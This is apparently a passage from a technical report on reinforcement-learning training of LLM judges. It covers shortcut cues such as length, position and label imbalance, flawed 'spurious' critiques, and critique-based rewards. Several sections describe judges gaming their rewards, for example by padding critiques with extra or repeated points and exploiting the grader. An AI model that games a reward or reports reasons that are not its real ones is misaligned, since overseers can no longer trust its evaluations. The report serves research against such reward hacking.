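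Whether a judge adopts a cue also depends on how accurate it can be without one. If careful checking gives the right verdict on 90% of mathematics pairs, the judge would earn less reward by relying on a cue, such as length, that is right 60% of the time. But if careful reading is right on only 55% of pairs of condolence letters, the judge would earn more by using the cue. By this arithmetic, a single judge could learn to check equations but choose letters by length, provided it can tell the two kinds of task apart.

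A flawed critique doesn't prove that the verdict rests on a cue. The DirectJudge control described earlier chose responses accurately without writing any critique, so a model can recognise the better response and still explain its choice badly. An outcome-only reward doesn't distinguish a sound verdict with a bad explanation from a verdict reached through a shortcut.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

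Wang and colleagues measured how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of response pairs for which people recorded their preferences and reasons. A program checked each of the judge's verdicts against the human preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's critique with the human reasons.

In one of the paper's examples, a judge compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical inaccuracies, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the king's weakness. The judge's verdict is right even though it missed these errors.

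Each rate below is the percentage of a judge's right verdicts, not of all pairs, that came with a flawed critique. The accuracy column comes from the paper's benchmark results for HelpSteer3, and the calculation behind the last column is explained below the table.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Most that fair guessing could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, distilled 7B version | 65.0% | 44.24% | 54% |
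| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 24% |

If a judge guesses fairly, its lucky guesses should be about as numerous as its unlucky ones. The unlucky ones can't outnumber its wrong verdicts. With an accuracy of $a$, lucky guesses therefore make up at most

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

of the right verdicts. Confident mistakes and wrong labels would make the true share smaller. Guessing could account for all of RM-R1's flawed critiques, but not for all of Claude's. The rest may reflect cues, good choices with poor explanations, or errors by the grader.

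Wang and colleagues found that, for all the models, right answers to math problems from MATH-500 very rarely came with invalid reasoning. This supports the two-verdict argument, although checking a derivation against a reference solution is also more clear-cut than comparing two critiques.

The grading method seems reasonably accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the version that compares only the core arguments matched 45 of 49 hand-assigned labels (92%), though with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques, which may partly explain why it had the lowest rate of the three. A critique can also differ from the human one because it gives another valid reason.

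These rates describe finished models. RM-R1 is a trained judge and the other two are prompted, so the differences between them don't show what judge training changed. The paper also compares the wording of two trained judges. The one with an outcome-only reward used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the one whose reward also covered the critique used 4,436. The first judge relied more on general words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". The comparison leaves out the starting model, so outcome-only training may have narrowed the vocabulary or the other reward may have widened it.

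### Spurious correctness before and after training

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing before-and-after test. It introduces a measure called spurious correctness, the share $S$ of a judge's correct verdicts whose critiques miss the real reason. The share of all pairs that the judge gets right for the real reason is then its accuracy multiplied by $1 - S$.

In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response sympathises and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other describes the user's anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first response for its bullet points reaches the right verdict but misses the real reason it is better, which is its empathy.

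Gemini-3-Pro measured this at scale by extracting from each pair's reference explanation the factors that decided the verdict, then checking whether the judge's critique explicitly named them. A critique failed if it missed the key error, contradicted the reference, included a made-up reason or was vague, for example if its only reason was that one response was more detailed. Spurious correctness therefore covers several faults, so a rise in it doesn't show that a judge is making up more reasons.

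Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on preference pairs covering general requests, code and mathematics, including HelpSteer3's training set. They used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, but the reward depended only on the outcome. Before and after training, they tested both models on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, a set of human votes on chatbot answers. All figures are percentages.

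| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after | Spurious correctness, before → after | Right for the right reason, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| 14B, PPE Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
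| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |

After training, the 14B judge was slightly more accurate on every test, but its stated reasons were clearly worse, a decline that accuracy alone would not show. On HelpSteer3, correct verdicts rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per 100 pairs. Of these, verdicts with a sound critique fell from 44.5 to 40.1, while those with an unsound critique rose from 29.6 to 35.4.

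The 8B judge doesn't show the same decline. Its spurious correctness fell by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and rose by 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other two tests. On RewardBench 2, it was right for the right reason more often after training, because its accuracy had risen by 6.5 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that optimising only for the verdict encourages superficial rules of thumb, which fits their 14B results well but has little support from their 8B results.

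After training, the two judges' rates of spurious correctness were within about 3 points of each other on all three tests. The 14B model had started with sounder critiques, so they had more room to get worse. The rates may have converged because the training data contained the same cues for both models. Two judges are too few to test this, and repeated runs could show how much of the change was due to chance.

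### Trained judges that differ widely

Lai and colleagues also tested three existing 32B judges whose main reinforcement-learning signal came from their verdicts. The table gives percentages on HelpSteer3, with the untrained Qwen3-14B for comparison.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B, distilled start | 73.2 | 50.7 |
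| RM-R1, 32B, Qwen instruct start | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 |

Their accuracy differs by less than 2 points, but their spurious correctness differs by 26. The RM-R1 judge that began from a Qwen instruct model did better on all three tests than Qwen3-14B, which had no judge training, so a judge trained with an outcome-only reward doesn't always give worse reasons than a model without judge training. But this judge is more than twice the size of Qwen3-14B and comes from an earlier generation of Qwen models, so a fair test would compare it with its own starting model.

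The gap between the two RM-R1 judges suggests that a judge's preparation before reinforcement learning matters. Only the instruct version was first trained on judgments written by stronger models, and those examples may have taught it to name the main reason for a verdict. The two judges also started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the differences either. Lai and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking versions of four prompted judges. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was lower with thinking for Qwen3-4B (34.9% vs. 44.8%), GPT-5 (11.7% vs. 20.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (12.5% vs. 15.7%), but higher for DeepSeek-V3.2 (29.5% vs. 24.9%). The reasons these models stated were usually better when they reasoned longer, but none of the models had the judge training this report covers.

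### Gemini-3-Pro as author and grader

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations in this study and also graded the critiques against them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, it was shown which response was labeled better and had to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. When a label is wrong or arbitrary, the reference explanation may therefore be as spurious as the critiques graded against it. PPE Preference probably contains many such labels, since even the most accurate model in the study matched only 69.8% of the dataset's labels.

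The HelpSteer3 references are stronger evidence because Gemini-3-Pro built them from the comments of several human annotators. It was instructed to treat those comments as true and merge them into one explanation, but it still chose which to emphasise when the annotators disagreed.

As a judge, Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three tests: 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE Preference. On PPE Preference it was less accurate than most of the other models, so its low rate there may reflect little more than its agreement with its own explanations.

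In their human-feedback study, Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. They found flawed critiques behind 26.10% of its correct verdicts, whereas Lai and colleagues put its spurious correctness at 12.4%. The two rates can be compared only roughly, because the teams used different references, graders and grading rules.

A verdict on a pair can also have more than one good reason. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly give the same reasons as the references. GPT-5's low rates suggest that the references aren't peculiar to Google's models. But strong models may share preferences, so their agreement doesn't prove that a reason is the one that mattered to people.

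The team checked Gemini-3-Pro's grading against human judgments on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs for which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. People compared Qwen's critiques with the same references Gemini had used, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. Because both relied on those references, the check supports the grading but doesn't test the references. It also covered only critiques from the untrained model.

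These problems matter less for the before-and-after comparison, in which both versions of a judge faced the same references and the same grader. Random grading errors would even make the change look smaller. If the grader misclassifies a share $e$ of critiques, whether sound or unsound, then

$$\text{measured rate} = e + (1 - 2e) \times \text{true rate}$$

With $e$ at 10%, the 14B judge's measured rise from 40.0% to 46.9% would correspond to a true rise from 37.5% to 46.1%.

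A change in writing style would be a more serious problem. If training made the judge's explanations shorter or vaguer, they would be less useful to a reader and the grader would fail more of them, even if the judge still chose responses for the same reasons. To find out what drives the verdict, a researcher could change a suspected cue, for instance by removing the bullet points from the better response, and see whether the judge changes its choice.

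### Always giving the more common label

Some shortcuts don't require the judge to look at the responses. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to assess individual steps in mathematical solutions. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, then writes an analysis and labels the new step correct or faulty.

A program labelled the steps. The policy completed the solution 16 times from each step, and under the simplest rule, the program labelled a step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This rule is lenient. If the policy recovers from a bad step only 5% of the time, the step still has a $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, chance of being labelled correct.

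With a 1.5B policy, 70.2% of the labels were "correct". A judge that always says "correct" would therefore earn the reward 70.2% of the time without reading anything. Even a judge that does read the step has reason to lean that way. To make "faulty" the better bet, the evidence has to be at least

$$\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 2.4$$

times as likely for a faulty step as for a correct one. Weaker signs of an error aren't worth acting on.

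GRPO makes this habit hard to train away. StepWiser's judge writes four analyses of each step, and if all four reach the verdict "correct", the step contributes nothing to the update. Training stalled in this way when the 7B judge's outputs became too uniform, so Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to keep the outputs more varied.

To balance the labels, they discard examples with the more common one until both are equally frequent. Out of 1,000 steps with the proportions above, they would keep all 298 faulty steps and 298 of the 702 correct ones. A judge that always says "correct" then earns the reward only half the time.

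To test the remedy, the team trained 7B judges with and without balancing and evaluated them on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first faulty step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmark's four parts under the simple labelling rule.

| Test set and training | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, balanced | 59.5% | 64.5% |
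| GSM8K, unbalanced | 31.5% | 94.0% |
| MATH, balanced | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| MATH, unbalanced | 34.0% | 79.6% |

Without balancing, the judge missed far more errors and approved far more sound solutions. Its average score on the whole benchmark was 40.0 instead of 53.8. That score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it drops sharply when either is low. Plain accuracy could have hidden the problem. On a version of the GSM8K test in which 70% of solutions were sound, the unbalanced judge would score 75% and the balanced one 63%.

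Xiong and colleagues also tried labels that depend on how much a step changes the policy's chance of success. For the 1.5B policy, 56.5% of these labels were "correct", much closer to an even split. Leaving out the balancing still lowered the 7B judge's score from 60.5 to 47.9, so even a modest imbalance may grow into a strong bias during training. Both judges wrote an analysis before each verdict, but this didn't prevent the bias. The bias made the judge too ready to call steps correct, whereas people might expect a model trained to criticise to be too doubtful.

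### Guessing by position

A pairwise judge gains less from position bias. If the better response is equally likely to be in either position, a judge that always chooses the first is right half the time, no better than chance. Training therefore gives a judge no incentive to learn this habit from scratch, but an outcome-only reward doesn't remove it from a judge that already has it and can't tell the responses apart.

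Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1's two remedies separately. One was training on every pair in both orders, and the other was a consistency reward, which the judge earned only if it was right in both. The table shows the 8B judge's results as percentages. "Changed verdict" means that the judge's choice depended on the order.

| Test and training | Right in original order | Right in both orders | Changed verdict |
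|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| PPE Correctness, both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| PPE Correctness, consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| JudgeBench, one random order | 48.3 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 63.1 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| JudgeBench, consistency reward | 52.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

On PPE Correctness, showing the judge both orders during training barely changed how often it contradicted itself, but the consistency reward reduced the rate from 36.8% to 28.7%. On JudgeBench the extra improvement was small, from 27.7% to 26.0%, which is a difference of about six pairs out of only 350.

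A judge can become more consistent without understanding more. On PPE Correctness, the judge's accuracy in a single order hardly changed. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%, so some verdicts that had depended on position became consistently wrong. Model size affected consistency more than the reward did. The 70B judge, trained on both orders without the consistency reward, changed its verdict on 21.9% of the same pairs.

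The consistency reward works against position guessing but not against choosing the longer response, because swapping the responses changes only their order. The next table compares the average reward for four simple strategies, assuming that the longer response is better in 60% of pairs.

| Strategy | Reward for each right verdict | Reward only if right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first response | 0.50 | 0 |
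| Toss a coin each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always choose the longer response | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check carefully, but slip at random 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Always choosing the longer response earns the same under both rewards, because the judge picks the same response in both orders. Under the consistency reward, its lead over tossing a coin grows from 0.10 to 0.35, and in this example it overtakes careful checking, which loses reward whenever the judge makes a mistake in either order. The example treats those mistakes as independent, but a hard pair tends to mislead a judge in both orders, so the reward shown for careful checking is probably too low. Still, a consistency reward could strengthen the incentive to prefer longer responses, and the J1 experiment doesn't test for this.

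The 8B pointwise version of J1 can't have position bias. It ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 9.4%, while the pairwise judge with the consistency reward ranked 43.9% correctly. But the pointwise version, too, could learn to give longer responses higher scores.

Balancing the data, as Xiong and colleagues did with labels, would address length more directly. If the longer response is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, a developer could discard 200 of those 600, so that the longer response wins in 400 pairs and loses in 400. Choosing by length would then be right only half the time. But developers can only balance cues they know about, and balancing many at once would soon use up the data. A critique reward can be used without knowing the cues, but it requires a reliable way to tell a sound reason from a poor one.

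## Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

A critique reward gives the judge credit for identifying what made one response better, so reaching the right verdict by a shortcut earns less. Three methods from 2026 compute this credit by comparing the judge's critique with a reference explanation. All three withhold the reward when the verdict is wrong, but they differ in how much they reward a right verdict with poor reasons.

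### Three formulas

The human-feedback method, which Wang and colleagues proposed after finding so many right verdicts with flawed critiques, keeps the ordinary reward and adds a bonus. A grader model picks out the main points in the judge's critique and in a human critique of the same pair, then counts the matches. If the human made $N_h$ main points, the judge made $N_j$ and $m$ of them match, precision is $m/N_j$, recall is $m/N_h$, and

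$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{N_j + N_h}$$

The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

R-Align, the method that Lai and colleagues propose against spurious correctness, is all or nothing:

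$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and the critique passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A critique passes if the grader finds that it names the factors that decided the verdict in the reference explanation.

The third method comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They use the name Rationale Consistency for the share of a human's reasons that a judge recovers. Their judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a grader matches the list one to one with the human's, so one broad reason can't count for several. The reward multiplies the result for the verdict by the average precision of the list:

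$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{k\ \text{matched}} P_k$$

Here $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 or 0, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human one. The sum includes only the positions of matching reasons, so a match near the top of the list earns more.

### One critique under all three

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter requesting a boiler repair. A human prefers response A for three reasons: it gives the date the boiler failed, asks for a repair by a set day, and avoids response B's threat to withhold rent. The judge also prefers A and gives four reasons, in this order: the date, a clearer layout, the repair deadline, and more detail.

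Two of the four reasons match, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and $F_1$ is 4/7, or 0.57, which is enough for the bonus. R-Align gives no reward if its reference treats the threat as a deciding factor, because the critique never mentions it. Rationale Consistency gives a reward of $(1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56$, because the matches are in first and third place.

The table shows how the rewards change when the judge alters its critique, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5.

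| Critique | Recall | $F_1$ | Human-feedback reward | R-Align reward | Rationale Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Same reasons, with layout and detail first | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Eight more reasons, the last of which mentions the threat | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1, if no reason is invented | 0.64 |
| As above, but the verdict is B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

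The choice of reward also changes how GRPO treats a correct verdict reached for poor reasons. For example, GRPO might sample eight critiques of one pair, of which three reach the correct verdict for sound reasons, three reach it for poor reasons and two reach the wrong verdict.

| Reward | Right, sound reasons | Right, poor reasons | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
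| Human-feedback bonus, $\lambda = 0.5$ | +0.96 | +0.11 | −1.61 |
| R-Align | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

With the bonus, training still slightly encourages the three critiques with poor reasons. R-Align discourages them as strongly as wrong verdicts. (Lai and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, so the last row shows what their reward would do under GRPO.)

Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the bonus also lets the judge learn from pairs on which every verdict is right. The size of $\lambda$ makes no difference on those pairs, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bonus without this division, so a small bonus has a small effect.

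### Grading against a human critique

Before choosing a reward, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of grading critiques on 49 examples from HelpSteer3, which they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. In one, a model saw the request, the responses and the critique, and judged directly whether the critique was right. The others compared the critique with the human critique. The table shows how many of the 49 labels each grader matched.

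| Grader | Asked directly | $F_1$ on main points | Recall on all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 (73%) | 45 (92%) | 46 (94%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 24 (49%) | 42 (86%) | 40 (82%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 (27%) | 36 (73%) | 37 (76%) |

With the human critique as a reference, the best grader got nine more examples right. The sample is so small that Gemini's true accuracy when asked directly could plausibly be between 60% and 84%, and the one-example difference between recall and $F_1$ is not meaningful. Still, all three graders did far better with a reference. GPT-4o-mini's direct answers were worse than random guessing, which suggests a consistent bias, such as approving nearly every critique.

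These graders were all prompted models, so the test doesn't rule out direct grading by a model trained for it. The DeepSeek meta-verifier described earlier also works without a reference, but it was trained on mathematicians' ratings.

Wang and colleagues chose $F_1$ on main points and used GPT-5-mini for training because it costs much less than Gemini. If the 86% figure for GPT-5-mini is typical, about one bonus decision in seven is wrong. They say this imperfect signal is one cause of unstable training.

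### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

HelpSteer3 supplies human critiques for 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set. For the rest, Wang and colleagues predict the reward with an auxiliary scalar model, built from the same starting model as the judge. Its input is the request, both responses and the judge's critique, and it is trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict a value between 0 and $1 + \lambda$. When the verdict is right, the reward is 1 plus any amount by which the prediction exceeds 1. A prediction of 1.3 therefore gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

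The judge's critiques change as it learns, so an auxiliary model trained only on early critiques gradually becomes less accurate. To prevent this, the team updates the auxiliary model at every training step. The judge critiques a new batch of pairs, the auxiliary model learns from those with human critiques, and the updated model scores the others.

To test this, the team hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two judges that started from distilled models.

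| Reward on pairs without a human critique | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Bonus from a fixed auxiliary model | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Bonus from an updated auxiliary model | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Updating the model added less than a point in each case. Updating it too fast, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch, lowered the Qwen judge's average to 54.1%.

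Giving a bonus on some pairs but not others, as in the first row, performed worse than giving no bonus at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals. The larger maximum reward on pairs with a bonus can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO compares each critique only with other critiques of the same pair.

### References written or edited by a stronger model

Human critiques are scarce, so R-Align has Gemini-3-Pro write or merge the reference explanations for every training pair, as it does for its tests. Calling Gemini for each grading decision during training would cost too much, so Lai and colleagues use the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Its decisions agreed with Gemini's at an F1 score of 83.5 on HelpSteer3 and 90.7 on RewardBench 2.

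As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B missed the real reason for 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. So it seems much better at recognising a reason than at finding one, which fits the 49-example test. Using different graders for training and testing also makes it less likely that the trained judge merely learned to score well with one grader. But both graders rely on references from Gemini, so the judge could still learn Gemini's preferences about what matters.

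*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* takes its references for Rationale Consistency from the human comments in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 splits the comments into separate points and discards vague, duplicate or conflicting ones. The team inspected 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the original comments.

GPT-5 is also told to keep only problems and errors. A judge trained on these lists is therefore rewarded for finding faults, and praising the better response increases its reward only if the praise also points to a fault in the other. Matching the judge's points against human ones should discourage it from putting invented faults near the top of its list, but the reward is calculated without checking unmatched faults against the response itself.

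### Results against outcome-only training

The judges in the R-Align comparison share the same starting models, data and settings, and differ only in the reward. Each cell gives the percentage for outcome-only training, then for R-Align.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 | 40.1 → 54.0 |
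| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 | 62.5 → 78.5 |
| 14B, PPE Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 | 35.6 → 48.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 47.8 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 | 66.1 → 70.3 |
| 8B, PPE Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 | 33.5 → 41.4 |

R-Align improved the judges' reasons in all six cases, but accuracy rose by more than a point in only one. The 14B model's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 40.0% before any judge training. Outcome-only training raised it by 6.9 points and R-Align lowered it by 10.8, which together make up the 17.7-point difference between the two trained versions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test measures the same thing that R-Align rewards.

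By contrast, the evidence for the human-feedback method is better on verdicts than on reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a 7B judge with and without the bonus. The bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, with gains from 0.4 points on LitBench, a test of creative writing, to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The paper reports averages of 61.6% without the bonus and 64.8% with it, but the second figure appears to leave out one benchmark. Averaging all seven published scores gives 63.4%, a gain of 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

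The same correction also shrinks the gain from restricting the bonus to right verdicts. When the team gave the bonus for wrong verdicts too, the average was 62.8%, so the restriction added 0.6 points rather than the 2.0 implied by the published average. The restriction may matter more in long runs, because without it the overlap between the judge's critiques and human ones stopped improving and sometimes fell late in training.

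Rationale Consistency produced the largest gains in accuracy, though on different benchmarks.

| Judge and test | Outcome-only | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the gains amount to about 32 pairs for the smaller judge and 22 for the larger.

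The team also measured what share of the human reasons a judge recovered when it could list only a fixed number of reasons. On HelpSteer3, the judge recovered 25.1% before training, 21.1% after outcome-only training and 37.2% with the critique reward. On 207 pairs of creative writing, which other annotators had assessed, the shares were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%. These results add to R-Align's evidence that outcome-only training can make a judge's reasons worse. On creative writing, the critique reward prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model.

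Another model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled the weaknesses in individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under outcome-only training, and fell to 0.05% with the critique reward. Part of that fall may be because the references list only faults. The seven kinds of weakness that DeepSeek-R1 looked for didn't include claiming a fault that the response doesn't have, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critique reward made such claims more or less common.

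### How judges game a critique reward

Wang and colleagues first measured overlap by recall. The judge learned to make too many critical points, since each one was another chance to match the human critique. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. This is direct evidence that a critique reward can itself cause a trained judge to overthink.

The formulas show why recall invites this. Under recall, an extra point can never lower the score, however unlikely it is to match. Under precision, it raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds the current precision, so a judge could do well by making one safe point and stopping. Under $F_1$, an extra point pays when its chance of matching is greater than

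$$\frac{m}{N_j + N_h}$$

which is half the current $F_1$. In the boiler example the threshold is 2/7, or 29%. Because the bonus also requires an $F_1$ above 0.5, a single extra point that fails to match would lower the score from 4/7 to 4/8 and lose the bonus.

The limit is tighter when the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake. The grader is then instructed to count that error as the human's only main point. A judge that names it and one other main point scores 0.67 and gets the bonus, but one that names it and two others scores exactly 0.50 and doesn't.

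Even so, $F_1$ didn't stop the gaming entirely. In longer runs, Wang and colleagues saw critiques become excessively long as the judge repeated the same criticisms. The bonus rose while the reward for right verdicts fell. Repetition should not have helped, because the formula counts each distinct point once. The judge had probably learned to exploit a weakness in the grader or the auxiliary model.

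In response, the team told the grader to check for repetition first and to give a score of zero if it found any. They report no token counts, so it's unclear how much longer the critiques became or how much the new instruction shortened them.

Average precision has a similar weakness to recall, although the reported results don't show a judge exploiting it. Unmatched reasons at the end of a list don't lower the reward, because the formula adds up precision only at the positions that match. In the example, adding eight reasons raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.64, even though seven of them matched nothing. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* fixes the length of the list in testing to prevent this kind of advantage, but not in training. A judge could therefore learn to put its best reasons first and then keep adding others.

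Li and colleagues check critiques in more detail. In EnGRICH, one model writes a list of key points for each pair, having learned from human critiques what such a list should contain. A second model marks whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly, omits it or misstates it. If the numbers are $m$, $u$ and $e$, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

and a right verdict earns $1 + \lambda q$. A misstated point counts twice as much against the judge as an omitted one, which should discourage guessing about the points on the list. But claims about anything else don't enter the formula. A critique that covered every key point and added five invented faults would still score 1.

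EnGRICH also uses pairs on which every verdict is wrong. It shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than both the human-feedback method and Rationale Consistency on seven benchmarks. The comparison with Rationale Consistency is uneven because that method could use only the 12,000 training pairs with human critiques, while EnGRICH used 60,000.

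Rewarding only the reasons causes a different problem. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* removed the verdict from the judge's reward, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### When several reasons are valid

A response can be better for more than one reason, and a judge that names a good reason missing from the reference gets less credit than it deserves. The human-feedback method still gives a reward of 1 for the right verdict, while R-Align gives 0, the same as for a wrong one. A judge trained with R-Align could therefore learn to avoid a sound reason because the reference left it out.

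Lai and colleagues reply that strong models mostly converge on the reference reasons. Even if every critique that failed the check on HelpSteer3 had given a valid alternative reason, the check would have wrongly rejected the critiques behind only about one in eight correct verdicts from GPT-5 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That limit may not hold for the 8B and 14B models that R-Align trains, which fail the check far more often.

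*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* finds that even the strongest models recover only about 40% of the human reasons. This may still be consistent with the reply, because the two papers measure different things. R-Align checks for the factors that decided the verdict, while Rationale Consistency counts every point on a list that averages 4.4 items. A judge that names only the most important of four points could pass R-Align's check and score 25% on Rationale Consistency. So strong models may agree with the references about the main reason but differ from people about much of the rest.

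One example from that paper shows how a valid reason can go unrewarded. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". The reference lists three faults in this response, including the lack of a source for the remark.

GPT-5 found all three, but second on its list it put another fault: the response turned to Howe without considering Douglas Hurd. This is a fair criticism, since Douglas Hurd did serve in Thatcher's cabinet. A human annotator had even mentioned that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the editing step discarded the comment as extraneous. Under the training reward, this extra reason would reduce GPT-5's score from 1 to

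$$\frac{1 + 2/3 + 3/4}{3} = 0.81$$

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to avoid the problem by scoring critiques without a reference explanation. They also point out the reverse error, in which a critique resembles the reference but relies on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, gives each critique three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports its claims, coverage whether it addresses the important differences between the responses, and decision support whether its claims justify the verdict. The overall score is

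$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{cover}} \times S_{\text{decide}})^{1/3}$$

so a critique with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55, while a simple average would give it 0.67. Soundness is the part that bears most directly on invented faults, because a model checks each factual claim against the evidence that the critique cites.

However, coverage brings back a kind of reference. A language model lists the important issues in each pair without seeing the critiques, and DeCert then measures how well the critique addresses that list. A valid reason missing from the list no longer counts as an error, but it earns no coverage.

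Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the highest-scoring critiques and then to prefer better critiques over worse ones, without using reinforcement learning. The resulting judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for a version trained on the same data but with critiques ranked only by their verdicts. On JudgeBench, it judged 52.0% of pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 48.3% for the verdict-only version. The 8B version of R-Align scored 72.8% and 48.6% on the same tests, but it was trained on different data by a different method, so the gap doesn't establish that scoring critiques without a reference explanation works better.

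## How trained judges compare with prompted reasoning models

The critique rewards just described improve trained judges, but a developer can also skip judge training and prompt a general reasoning model, which may be larger and newer than any trained judge. Published comparisons of the two approaches mix the question of what judge training adds to a model with the question of which judge gives the best verdicts for its cost.

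### What a fair comparison holds fixed

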